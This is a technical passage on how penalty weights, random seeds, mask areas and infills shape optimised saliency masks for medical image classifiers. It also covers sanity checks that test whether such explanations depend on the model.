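Suppose the optimiser considers marking one more region, which touches none of the others. The region has area *a* and edge length *e*, and deleting it lowers the score by Δ. The penalties rise by λ₁*a* + λ₂*e* while the score falls by Δ, so the objective improves only if

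$$\Delta > \lambda_1 a + \lambda_2 e$$

This break-even rule assumes that the regions are separate, because joining two regions can shorten their total edge. That is why the best smooth mask in the four-pixel example included a pixel that hardly mattered.

Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.90. Of this, 0.15 remains whatever the mask deletes. An opacity of 20 by 20 pixels adds 0.40, a side marker of 10 by 10 pixels adds 0.15, and twenty one-pixel spots, at least 10 pixels apart, together add 0.20. The score loses a part's share only when the mask deletes the whole part, and the twenty spots count as one part. The table shows the penalty for deleting each part.

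| λ₁ | λ₂ | Opacity (adds 0.40; area 400, edge 80) | Marker (adds 0.15; area 100, edge 40) | Spots (add 0.20; area 20, edge 80) | Marked | Remaining score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.082 | All three | 0.15 |
| 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.280 | 0.130 | 0.242 | Opacity and marker | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.360 | 0.170 | 0.322 | Opacity | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.480 | 0.140 | 0.100 | Marker and spots | 0.55 |
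| 0.0001 | 0.003, at double resolution | 0.640 | 0.280 | 0.488 | Nothing | 0.90 |

With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.004, a clinician would see a neat patch on the opacity and no sign that the classifier also relies on the side marker. Lowering λ₂ to 0.003 reveals this shortcut. The remaining score also shows that the first mask is incomplete. Deleting the entire image would leave a score of 0.15, but the first mask leaves 0.50, so 0.35 of the score must come from something unmarked.

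Raising the two weights removes parts from the mask in opposite orders. The spots add 0.0100 to the score per pixel of area, the marker 0.0015 and the opacity 0.0010, so raising the area weight removes the opacity first. The opacity adds 0.0050 per unit of edge, the marker 0.0038 and the spots 0.0025, so raising the edge weight removes the spots first. A developer who wants a smaller, cleaner mask can therefore get the opacity alone by raising the edge weight, or everything except the opacity by raising the area weight.

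The last row uses the same weights as the second, but each pixel is split into four. Measured in pixels, areas are four times as large and edges twice as long, so the penalties now outweigh the benefit of marking any part. Dividing λ₁ by 4 and λ₂ by 2 would restore the original mask. If the software averages the penalties over all pixels instead of summing them, the area penalty stays the same at any resolution, but doubling the resolution halves the edge penalty. So a vendor who moves to larger images and keeps the old weights has changed the explanation method, even if the classifier's output for the patient is the same.

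The rule can't predict a real mask exactly, because a real classifier doesn't add up fixed shares, real masks have values between 0 and 1, and the optimiser may miss the best mask. But it does show that an unmarked region may still matter to the classifier.

### Very small objects

The break-even rule only partly supports Fong and Vedaldi's view that the penalties made their method miss very small objects. With their default weights, marking a single isolated block of the 28 by 28 mask adds a penalty of 0.0001 for its area and 0.04 for its four sides. Marking a tiny object that carries most of the score should change the score by much more than that.

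The coarse mask may be an equally important cause. Their software also blurs the enlarged mask, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. By a rough calculation, marking one block of 8 by 8 pixels then deletes only about a third of the image content at the block's centre, and less towards its edges. To delete a small object completely, the mask has to include the surrounding blocks.

By contrast, twenty isolated blocks, for example on the scattered red dots of early diabetic eye disease, would add about 0.80 in penalties, nearly all of it for edges. A soft mask can reduce this penalty by deleting each dot only halfway, but then the dots look faint. If the software applies a high threshold, they disappear, and the clinician could see no marked findings on a retina that the classifier labelled as diseased.

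The weights also differ between experiments in the same paper. To test how well their masks locate objects, Fong and Vedaldi raised λ₁ from 0.0001 to 0.001 and lowered β from 3 to 2. They also made the optimiser suppress the five highest-scoring classes instead of one. With the higher λ₁, deleting the whole image adds a penalty of 0.78 instead of 0.078, so the size of the deleted area starts to matter. The published localisation results therefore come from different masks than the default settings produce, and a vendor who cites those results should use the same settings.

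Even with the adjusted weights, the masks did only moderately well at pointing to objects in about 20,000 everyday photographs. The mask's strongest point was on the right kind of object in 37.5% of cases, compared with 27.9% for always choosing the centre and 41.1% for Grad-CAM. Sliding a blurred circle with a fixed radius of 17.5 pixels across the picture, which uses no penalty weights, reached 45.4%. This test measures plausibility, and Fong and Vedaldi did not expect a method that looks for minimal evidence to excel at it.

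### What a random seed can change

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested how much such settings matter for seven explanation methods, including Fong and Vedaldi's. It used 1,735 everyday photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, each in an ordinary version and a robust version trained to resist small adversarial changes.

These tests of Fong and Vedaldi's method varied the random seed, the strength of the blur and the number of iterations, but not λ₁ or λ₂, so the results are only indirect evidence about the weights. They do show how much a mask can depend on choices unrelated to the patient or the classifier.

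The seed mattered because Bansal and colleagues replaced the central disc with a random starting mask. They argue that the disc strongly favours one type of explanation, and note that users often start from random masks in practice. They compared the mask from one seed with the masks from four others. A similarity of 1 means the masks are identical. The other rows give the average of an accuracy measure, with its typical standard deviation between seeds for the same photograph in brackets.

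| Fong and Vedaldi's method | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | Robust GoogLeNet | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between seeds | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Localisation error | 0.24 (0.15) | 0.27 (0.19) | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.29 (0.09) |
| Insertion | 0.53 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.06) | 0.40 (0.02) | 0.43 (0.02) |
| Deletion | 0.13 (0.03) | 0.21 (0.05) | 0.12 (0.01) | 0.14 (0.01) |

Insertion and deletion measure how quickly the score changes as pixels are restored or removed in the order given by the mask. These two measures varied much less than the localisation error, which for the ordinary classifiers typically varied by well over half its average. Two masks can therefore do about equally well on both measures and still point to different places, and the location is what matters to a clinician.

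Averages over a dataset hide this variation. If the seed shifts each photograph's result independently, the shifts largely cancel. With 1,735 photographs, a typical variation of 0.04 per image shrinks to about 0.001 in the average. A developer could run the method five times, get nearly the same average each time and report that the method is stable, even though individual patients' masks changed noticeably between runs.

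Settings that shift all images' scores in the same direction do change the average. The average insertion score varied 16.6 times as much across blur strengths as across seeds, and 74 times as much across iteration counts. Some of the variation across iteration counts comes from stopping far too early, since one run had only 10 steps and the default is 300.

Running the optimiser for longer doesn't necessarily make the mask more stable. For a photograph of a couch, the ResNet-50 mask looked stable after 209 steps, noisy after 289, 309 and 319, stable again after 379 and 409, and noisy after 449. The default of 300 steps would have stopped the optimiser during a noisy stretch, though this was one of the two most extreme cases in the dataset. On the robust ResNet-50, the mask for the same photograph converged in about 10 steps.

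Across the tested settings and measures, the accuracy of explanations for the robust classifiers varied 2.4 times less on average. But robust training also made the classifiers themselves less accurate, as it did for the classifiers of diabetic eye disease. On the full set of test photographs, accuracy fell from 69% to 51% for GoogLeNet and from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50. It would be odd for a hospital to accept a much less accurate classifier in order to get more stable explanations.

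Methods without penalties also have size settings. One such method slides a grey patch over the image and records how far the score falls at each position. Bansal and colleagues applied it to a picture in which a tennis ball was 84 pixels wide, and patches of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map because they covered too little of the ball to affect the score. When the ball was only 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the highlighted region grow beyond it. A radiologist doesn't know in advance how large the classifier's evidence is, so no patch size is obviously correct.

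There appears to be no direct replication of this study from 2025 or 2026, but recent work covers parts of the question. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still describes inconsistency as a significant concern, though it reports no new measurements. It attributes the inconsistency partly to learned masks, because random steps in the optimisation lead to different results, and also to the choice of infill and the optimiser's settings.

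*Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) reaches a more reassuring conclusion, that its own method is stable and reliable, because the insertion and deletion scores of several methods hardly changed across three random seeds. If those scores are averages over many images, as is usual, they can hide variation between individual explanations, as Bansal and colleagues found. Showing that the method is stable would require comparing the maps for each image across seeds.

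An auditor sometimes wants the average, though. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) retrains the same classifiers with different seeds, which can change their heatmaps. It then correlates the classifiers' rankings of image regions, and most of these correlations are stable across training runs. So a finding such as "this classifier relies on the corner of the image" may hold across a dataset even when the map for one patient isn't reproducible.

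The closest recent evidence on regularisation weights comes from the related problem of finding which training examples influenced a prediction. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), raising a regularisation weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled one method's accuracy score. The best settings differed between datasets and models, and the effect of one setting could depend on another. These methods don't produce masks, so the numbers don't carry over, but mask weights chosen for everyday photographs are still unlikely to suit mammograms.

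### Fixing the area instead of weighting it

Fong and Vedaldi, who proposed the 2017 objective, later criticised its weights in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019). The paper points out that the score, area and smoothness of a mask have no common unit. For example, no fixed number of pixels of area is equivalent to a 0.1 drop in the score. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them.

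Their alternative fixes the area *a* in advance, for example at 10% of the image, and searches for the best mask of that size:

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m\in\mathcal{M},\; \text{area}(m)=a}\; f\big(\Phi(x;m)\big)$$

This is a preservation objective, and 𝓜 is a set of masks that are smooth by construction. They compute a mask for each of several areas and report the smallest mask that keeps the score at or above a chosen level, usually the score of the original image. They call this mask an extremal perturbation.

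The software enforces the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with a target list of zeros and ones. Suppose a mask has four pixels and should keep two of them, so the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The mask (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) after sorting, and its penalty, the sum of squared differences from the target, is 0.10. A uniform mask of 0.5 has the same total but a penalty of 1.00. The penalty therefore enforces the area and also discourages values between 0 and 1.

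This penalty still has a weight λ, but unlike the weights in the earlier objective, λ should hardly affect the result once it is high enough. Fong and colleagues start it at 300 and double it twice during the 1,600 steps, which almost forces the mask to match the target. Smoothness needs no weight because each value of a coarse mask spreads into a soft disc of fixed width, and the full mask takes the highest value at each pixel.

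They write that these changes remove all adjustable settings from the optimisation problem. The changes do remove the settings for the trade-off between terms, but others remain. The width of the disc limits how small a marked region can be, so with a wide disc the mask could still cover a small lesion and the tissue around it. Someone also has to choose the strength of the blur and how much of the score the mask must preserve.

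Someone also has to choose which mask areas to try. To test how well the masks locate objects, Fong and colleagues used areas from 2.5% to 20% of the image for one collection of photographs, and from 1.8% to 10% for another because its objects are smaller. That is reasonable, but it builds knowledge of the expected answer into the explanation. The gaps between the areas also affect the result. Their standard list is 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so if the classifier needed 11% of an X-ray, the method would return 20%.

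A fixed area can also hide the shortcut in the invented X-ray. Suppose a deletion mask can mark only a limited number of pixels and ignores edges. With a limit of 120 to 399 pixels, the best choice is the spots and the side marker, which together remove 0.35. At 400 pixels, the best choice becomes the opacity, which removes 0.40 alone. The mask then leaves out the marker until the limit reaches 520 pixels, when all three fit. An auditor who tried only a limit of 450 would see the opacity and the spots but miss the marker.

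Requiring an exact area can also force the mask to include irrelevant pixels. If the mask must mark 200 pixels but only the 120 in the marker and the spots are worth deleting, the optimiser has to put the other 80 somewhere, and the reader can't distinguish them from the rest. An upper limit avoids this because the mask can be smaller than the limit.

As expected, for 98.45% of the everyday photographs tested, the score never fell as the preserved area grew towards the smallest sufficient size. Comparing masks of different areas can also show which part of an object the classifier needs first, such as an elephant's tusk. Accuracy at pointing to objects was close to Grad-CAM's, higher in one of four comparisons (88.0% against 86.6%) and slightly lower in the other three.

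For a clinician, the main advantage of an area is that it can be interpreted directly. For example, somebody can check the claim that the classifier keeps its score when it is given only a particular 10% of the X-ray. A weight such as λ₁ = 0.0001 is meaningless without the image size, the mask size and the rest of the objective.

### A pixel budget for retinal vessels

*SSplain* applies a hard limit to retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retina in premature babies. The vessels tend to become wider and more winding as the disease gets worse. Before classification, software reduces each photograph to the vessels on a black background. With ⊙ for multiplication pixel by pixel, the mask solves

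$$\min_m\; \ell\big(f(x\odot m),\,y\big) + \lambda\sum_u \lVert\nabla m(u)\rVert_1$$

under three conditions. The mask may have at most a given number of non-zero pixels, its values must lie between 0 and 1, and it must be zero wherever the image is black. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives a high score to the label *y*, so this is a preservation objective. Multiplying by the mask replaces removed vessels with black, which is already the colour of the background and so less foreign than grey would be on a chest X-ray.

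The optimiser handles the conditions in turn. It first improves the mask by gradient steps. It then keeps as many of the highest values as the budget allows and sets the rest to zero, and separately sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A further term keeps the results close to each other, and the cycle repeats 50 times. The default budget is 50% of the vessel pixels, and λ is 0.00001.

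That λ is so small that a thousand full jumps between neighbouring mask values add only 0.01 to the loss, about as much as a drop in the classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.89. The developers used a λ 100 times as large for pictures of handwritten digits and 10 times as large for pictures of clothing. The hard limit removes one weight, but λ still has to suit the dataset.

*SSplain* compares its masks with those of nine other explanation methods, including extremal perturbations, on 100 retinal images. The classifier follows a design with a published balanced accuracy of 91%. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each class, so that common classes don't dominate.) The classifier's accuracy recovered fastest with *SSplain* when pixels were restored in the order given by each mask, and fell fastest when they were removed. The pixels restored with *SSplain* also formed longer connected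 stretches of vessel and matched wide and winding vessels more closely. But on the pictures of clothing, two of the other methods did better when pixels were removed.

The comparison on retinal images favours *SSplain* in one respect, because its masks can lie only on vessels, while most of the competing methods can also select black background. Restoring a black pixel to a black image changes nothing, so a method that selects background wastes some of the pixels it is allowed to restore. A second comparison, at equal amounts of restored brightness, partly corrects for this, and *SSplain*'s masks still matched wide and winding vessels better.

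The restriction also means that marks on the vessels are not evidence that the classifier relies on vessels, because the marks could not have appeared anywhere else. If the classifier responded to the shape of an area without vessels, for example, the mask could not show it. In a separate comparison on sample images, the developers lifted the restriction and the masks still stayed on the vessels, whereas extremal perturbations included background. This is some evidence that the classifier relies on vessels, but black background pixels stay black whatever mask value they are multiplied by, so including them in a preservation mask would use up its limited budget for little benefit.

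In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, the full objective did better than versions without the pixel budget, the smoothing, or both. It did better in the tests that remove and restore pixels and in connectedness. But every version kept the vessel restriction, so the ablation can't show how much of the result comes from that restriction.

The developers also tried budgets of 75%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 10% of the vessel pixels, and those below 50% gave worse results. They describe a training set of 5,561 images and a test set of 100, but no third set for choosing the settings. They may therefore have chosen the 50% budget using the test images, and the same doubt applies to Charachon and colleagues' loss weights. The published pictures show only the top 5% of pixels, a much stricter cut than the budget.

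The starting mask also affects the result. *SSplain* starts with mask values proportional to the brightness of the image, so the mask resembles the vessels before optimisation begins. Starting from a uniform mask gave explanations that were less sparse, less smooth and worse on every measure, even with 400 cycles instead of 50. Some of the smoothness may therefore come from the image itself. If wide vessels are also brighter in these images, brightness could partly explain the preference for wide vessels too. However, the mask did change when the developers replaced the classifier's learned weights with random ones, so it also depends on the classifier.

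Another unusual choice is that *y* in the main experiments is the diagnosis agreed by three experts, not the classifier's own answer. When the classifier is wrong, the mask therefore shows which vessels would best support the correct answer, not why the classifier gave the wrong one. A clinic would have no expert diagnosis to use for a new patient. The developers repeated the tests with the classifier's own answers, and *SSplain* again ranked first on the retinal images, so the ranking doesn't depend on this choice.

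### Choosing and reporting the weights

No formula gives the right weights, but a developer can choose them in a way that an auditor can check:

1. Before computing any masks, set aside some images for choosing the settings and others for the final test. Write down the criterion that will decide between settings.
2. Decide which finding the mask must never miss, and use the break-even rule to limit the weights. In the invented X-ray, a mask with λ₁ = 0.0001 can show the side marker only if λ₂ is below 0.0035.
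3. Compute masks for a grid of weights, for instance a tenth, a third, one, three and ten times the starting value for both λ₁ and λ₂. Repeat each combination with several random seeds.
4. Choose one combination by the criterion, fix it, and run the final test once.
5. Repeat the whole procedure after any change to the classifier, the image size or the type of scanner.

The grid has to vary both weights together. In the invented example, with λ₁ fixed at 0.0001, raising λ₂ removes the spots, then the marker, then the opacity. No value of λ₂ produces the mask that shows the marker without the opacity, so a sweep of λ₂ alone would make the opacity look like the only dependable part of the mask.

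The criterion for choosing the weights matters as much as the grid of values tried. Choosing them by overlap with radiologists' outlines selects masks that look right, and would favour the setting that hides the side marker. Choosing them by how far the score falls after deletion favours adversarial artefacts. A better criterion is whether deleting the region lowers the score and the region alone restores it, both tested with an infill that the optimiser never used. Developers can also add an artificial marker to some training images, confirm that the classifier has learned to rely on it, and prefer regularisation weights that produce masks revealing it.

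*PnPXAI* (2025) describes a tool that automatically tries different settings for each explanation method and keeps those that score best on a measure fixed in advance. In its example, a classifier looks for liver tumours on CT slices, and most of the methods highlighted the part of the liver containing the tumour. Fixing the measure prevents a developer from choosing settings by hand because the picture looks good. An auditor should still ask whether the tool chooses settings once for the whole dataset or separately for each patient. If it chooses them for each patient, a difference between two patients' masks may come from the settings.

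Reporting only the best combination would leave out the rest of the sweep's results. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), which explains why a model rates two items as similar, sets a useful example by publishing a gallery of results across its settings. It also reports how the variation between seeds shrinks as the method uses more random masks, and warns that its numbers do not apply to every use. For optimised masks, the report should give the weights, whether each penalty is a sum or an average, the size of the mask, β, the infill, the starting mask, the number of steps and the final threshold. It should also give the variation between seeds for individual images, because the average hides it.

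The simplest summary for a single patient is a map of how often each pixel is marked across the sweep. In the four settings at normal resolution, the opacity and the side marker would each appear three times and the spots twice. The map would show the marker as prominently as the opacity, even though one of those settings hides the marker completely. These frequencies depend on which weights are in the grid, so they are not probabilities. A grid with more high values of λ₂ would make the marker look less important.

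A full sweep is feasible for a sample of images during an audit but not for every patient in a clinic. *SSplain* needed about 30 seconds per retinal image on an ordinary processor, so 25 combinations with three seeds each would take about 37 minutes. Extremal perturbations took 222 seconds for one run, so the same sweep would take more than four and a half hours. Instead of running a full sweep, a clinical display could show masks from three settings fixed during the audit, with the remaining score beside each one and the score of the fully deleted image for comparison.

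## Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

A mask that stays the same across a sweep of penalty weights may still depend little on the classifier, because the penalties and the image might produce a similar mask with any classifier. An examiner can test this by changing one thing at a time, such as the random seed, the classifier's parameters or the infill, and checking whether the mask changes as it should.

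The tests below run roughly from least to most demanding, and the early results help to interpret the later ones. If two runs on the same X-ray give different masks, a mask from a deliberately damaged classifier will differ too, and that difference doesn't show that the explanation depends on the model. The main studies applied these tests to gradient maps, Grad-CAM and similar methods, so their results don't show how optimised masks would perform.

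### Repeat the search, then change the image slightly

The examiner computes the mask five times, changing only the seed, then averages the overlap score (IoU) over the ten possible pairs. This average shows how much masks for that patient vary by chance. Bansal and colleagues found that changing the seed can move an optimised mask considerably. If the method has no random steps, the examiner varies the starting mask instead.

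In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three medical datasets by changing the images in ways that a radiologist would hardly notice. Some changes imitated ordinary noise, with speckle, JPEG compression or reduced contrast. For others, an optimiser searched for a tiny alteration that kept the classifier's label but made the most important pixels in the original explanation map look unimportant. Explanations were often unstable even when the change was invisible. Some methods consistently withstood the deliberate attack. Under ordinary noise, the ranking of methods depended on the measure used, because some kept the marked region in place while others preserved the map's individual pixel values.

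When an X-ray is altered, its saliency map may change because the classifier now relies on different tissue, even if the explanation method is working correctly. The label may stay "pneumonia", for example, while its score drops from 0.91 to 0.60. The examiner should therefore record the score for every altered image and be most suspicious when the map changes but the score does not. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* uses prediction-saliency correlation to evaluate maps on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. It includes a research prototype from a commercial vendor, so such tests can also be run on models from outside the laboratory.

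Passing this test shows only that the mask is stable. A program that always marked the lower lobes would also pass, without using the classifier at all.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested a different kind of stability, which they call repeatability. They trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps from the two classifiers using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The study covered eight gradient-based, Grad-CAM and related methods but no optimised masks. It used 10,675 chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia.

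Average repeatability ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 for pneumothorax and from 0.27 to 0.84 for pneumonia. Two networks trained to outline a pneumothorax agreed much better, at 0.98, but both had learned to copy the same human outlines. Two classifiers may reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, so low repeatability could correctly reflect a difference between the models. Arun and colleagues accept that explanations need not agree across models, but consider some agreement desirable.

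High repeatability is also ambiguous, because a map that ignored the classifier would be perfectly repeatable. XRAI, the most repeatable method, builds its map from whole regions of the image. It also located disease best, but it failed the next test on both datasets.

### Randomise the classifier's parameters

The examiner now replaces the classifier's learned parameters with random numbers and repeats the search. This erases what the classifier had learned about pneumonia, so if the mask hardly changes, it can't have depended on that learning.

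Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Using classifiers of everyday photographs, handwritten digits and clothing, they randomised the network's layers progressively from output to input and, in a separate experiment, randomised single layers. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided Backprop is a gradient map that discards negative values on its way back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Both produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, which traces outlines without any classifier.

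They also showed that judging the change by eye is unreliable. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image gradually appears from a blank baseline. Its map of a bird still showed the bird after they randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had broken down. They mentioned optimised masks but did not test them.

Arun and colleagues repeated the test on chest X-rays. A method passed if its maps before and after randomisation were less alike than maps of two different patients. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two failed for pneumonia. Guided Backprop passed on both datasets after failing in 2018, and plain gradient maps failed for pneumothorax after passing in 2018. The result therefore depends on the images and the pass mark as well as on the method.

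An average can hide images whose maps still resemble the originals after the model is randomised. Hassan, Hathah and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques*, randomised a brain MRI classifier and compared its Grad-CAM maps for 200 images before and after. The average rank correlation was within 0.04 of zero for scans with and without tumours, and they conclude that the maps depend on the learned parameters. But the standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.44. If the correlations are roughly normally distributed, about one image in eight had a correlation above 0.5. Coarse maps have few independent values, so they can correlate by chance. The examiner should therefore randomise the classifier several times for each image before drawing a conclusion about one patient.

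Optimised masks can pass this test too easily. A randomised classifier may give almost the same score whatever the mask removes, so no region lowers the score enough to outweigh its penalty, and the best deletion mask is empty. That mask differs from the red patch on the pneumonia patient's lung, but any objective with a sparsity penalty would produce this difference. *SSplain*'s masks also changed when the classifier was randomised, which shows that they depend at least partly on the classifier, but the penalties could still have a strong influence.

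### Criticisms of the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test rewards noise. For two patches *A* and *B*, taken from the same place in two maps, the structural similarity is

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B) = q(A,B)\times\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}$$

Here *q* compares the average values of the two patches and is at most 1, cov is the covariance between the patches, var is the variance within a patch, and *c* is a small constant. If an explanation method outputs random noise, the covariance is about zero. If both variances are 0.05 and *c* is 0.0009, the usual choice for values from 0 to 1, the fraction is only 0.009. Such a method ignores both the image and the classifier, but it would get an almost perfect result because its maps always change.

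Optimised masks vary with the seed, so the overlap between masks from the trained and randomised classifiers should be compared with the overlap between repeated runs on the trained classifier. Suppose masks from the trained classifier overlap each other by 0.60 on average and overlap masks from the randomised classifier by 0.55. Randomising the classifier then lowers the overlap by only 0.05, and most of the mismatch that the 0.55 figure shows is chance variation between runs.

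The second objection is that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are randomised. The lower layers still detect the same features as before, so anything they don't respond to, such as a uniform background, remains irrelevant to the output. Networks with skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged alongside its output, preserve even more. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the original ones. The objection is much weaker once every layer is random.

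Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with one that blurs parts of the image and measures the effect on the classifier's score. Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradient maps in the blurring test but worse under randomisation. Both tests have weaknesses, since randomisation produces implausible classifiers and blurring produces implausible images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes depends on the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight the object because there is little else to highlight. When the pictures contained two objects and only one determined the label, the maps from trained and random networks looked different, and Guided Backprop passed. A chest X-ray contains many structures that a map could highlight, but a tightly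 cropped picture of a skin lesion may not.

These objections don't refute the idea behind the test. Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation should be sensitive to the model's parameters, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. The 2018 paper presents the test mainly as a way to rule methods out. If a method fails under full randomisation on images with several structures, that is good evidence against using it to explain what a classifier has learned, but passing is weak evidence in its favour.

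### When a mask can lie on only one structure

Some methods can mark only a chosen structure, such as the retinal vessels. Randomising the model can change the resulting mask completely, even if the restriction determines the mask's shape.

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, of which 1,000 are vessel, and the method has to mark 500 vessel pixels. If the selections for the trained and randomised classifiers are unrelated, the two masks will share about 250 pixels and cover 750 between them, for an overlap of 0.33. An examiner would rightly conclude that the selection had changed. But both masks would still look like winding vessels, because the method can only mark vessel pixels.

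The change therefore shows only that the choice *among* vessels depends on the classifier. To test whether the classifier relies more on vessels than on the rest of the retina, the examiner has to lift the restriction and use images in which the rest is still visible.

The restriction also changes what counts as a low overlap. Without it, two unrelated masks of 500 pixels would share only about 25 pixels, an overlap of 0.03, so an overlap of 0.33 would suggest that something other than the classifier was shaping both masks. The examiner should therefore draw random masks under the same restriction and calculate their overlap before interpreting a measured one.

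### Run the same penalties with an untrained classifier

The randomisation test measures how much a mask changes. An examiner can also check what the method produces when the network has learned nothing. The examiner builds, for example, 20 untrained networks with the classifier's architecture, keeps every other setting the same, and computes masks for the same patients. If these masks have the same size, position or soft outline as the ones shown to clinicians, those properties probably come from the method.

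The examiner should first scale up the untrained network's scores to avoid empty masks. For example, if deleting the entire image lowers the trained classifier's score by 0.76 but the untrained network's score by 0.01, multiplying the untrained network's output by 76 makes the two comparable. Without this scaling, the same λ is in effect 76 times as strong for the untrained network.

An even simpler control is a fake classifier that gives every image the same score. The best mask under Fong and Vedaldi's objective is then empty. A method with a fixed area must still mark something, but the classifier does not determine where.

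Even an untrained network can produce explanations that reflect the structure of an image. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single layer of random filters and found that its gradient maps highlight edges. Pixels in a uniform area get similar values because their surroundings are similar, so pixels at an edge stand out. On a chest X-ray, an untrained network could therefore produce masks that follow the ribs or the border of the heart.

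Their second test is a useful addition if the examiner can train a classifier. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Gradient maps changed substantially, but Guided Backprop still produced a sensible-looking map that marked most of a handwritten digit. If a mask method still marks the lower lobes when the classifier has learned shuffled diagnoses, those marks are not evidence of a link between the lower lobes and pneumonia.

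Arun and colleagues measured how well the maps matched radiologists' boxes around pneumonia, and their results show how much of this match can remain without any learning. Maps from the randomised classifier matched the boxes *better* than maps from the trained one for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, and for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. There was no significant difference for plain Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop.

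They also tried a map that used neither the classifier nor the patient's X-ray, only the average of all the boxes in the training and validation images. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.465, better than every explanation method except XRAI, which scored 0.519. Pneumonia tends to occur in the same parts of an X-ray, so any method that favours those parts will score fairly well. An examiner should include an average mask like this in every comparison with radiologists' markings.

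Passing the test shows that the penalties and the untrained architecture don't produce the mask on their own, but it doesn't rule out adversarial artefacts. These artefacts depend on weaknesses that the classifier acquired in training, so they usually disappear when its parameters are random, as a faithful explanation would.

### Change the infill

To detect artefacts, the examiner tests the finished mask with infills that the optimiser never used. If the search used blur, these could be noise and generated healthy tissue. With each infill, deleting the marked region should lower the classifier's score, and showing only that region should restore it. A mask that works only with blur may be an artefact.

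A test that removes highlighted pixels needs a control mask, because removing almost any part of an image may affect the score. Hassan and colleagues replaced the 10% of pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest with a uniform grey, and the classifier's confidence fell by 0.44 to 0.45. It fell by 0.09 to 0.10 when they replaced random pixels and by 0.05 to 0.06 when they replaced the lowest-ranked ones. This is good evidence that the highlighted pixels had more influence than others when the replacement was grey.

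However, the fall was equally large for scans without a tumour, which had no lesion to cover. A grey patch in a healthy brain might look like a tumour, and random pixels would not have this effect if they were scattered. A better control is a mask of the same size and shape, for example one computed for another patient, which creates a similar patch in a typical position.

Developers often report deletion and insertion scores instead. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels in the order given by the mask and averages the classifier score over *K* steps:

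$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(\Phi(x;m_k)\big)$$

Here *m*ₖ is a mask that removes the highest-ranked fraction *k*/*K* of the pixels, and a low *D* counts as good. The insertion score restores pixels in the same order, and a high value counts as good.

These scores favour optimised masks because the search has already minimised nearly the same quantity. The deletion objective contains *f*(Φ(*x*; *m*)), the classifier's score after masking, and the sparsity penalty favours masks that lower it with few pixels. A low *D* also requires the classifier's score to fall after few pixels are removed. Both calculations usually use the same classifier, patient image and infill, so the result resembles a classifier's accuracy on its training images. Preservation masks have the same advantage on insertion. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM, which are computed without masking the image, don't have it.

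The deletion score and the search objective do not overlap completely, because the search optimises one soft mask and the score averages over many mask sizes. But the overlap can still give optimised masks enough of an advantage to reward artefacts. Suppose one mask covers the patient's opacity, and the classifier's output falls to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20 as 5%, 10% and 15% of the pixels are removed, for an average of 0.37. A second mask exploits a weakness in the classifier and lowers the output to 0.10, 0.06 and 0.06, for an average of 0.07. Since a lower average counts as better, the deletion score ranks the artefact far above the mask that covers the opacity.

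If a vendor reports that an optimised mask has the best deletion score, the score mainly shows that the optimiser worked. The result means more if the methods rank in the same order with new infills. Even then, all the infills may be unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

### Remove the marked pixels and retrain

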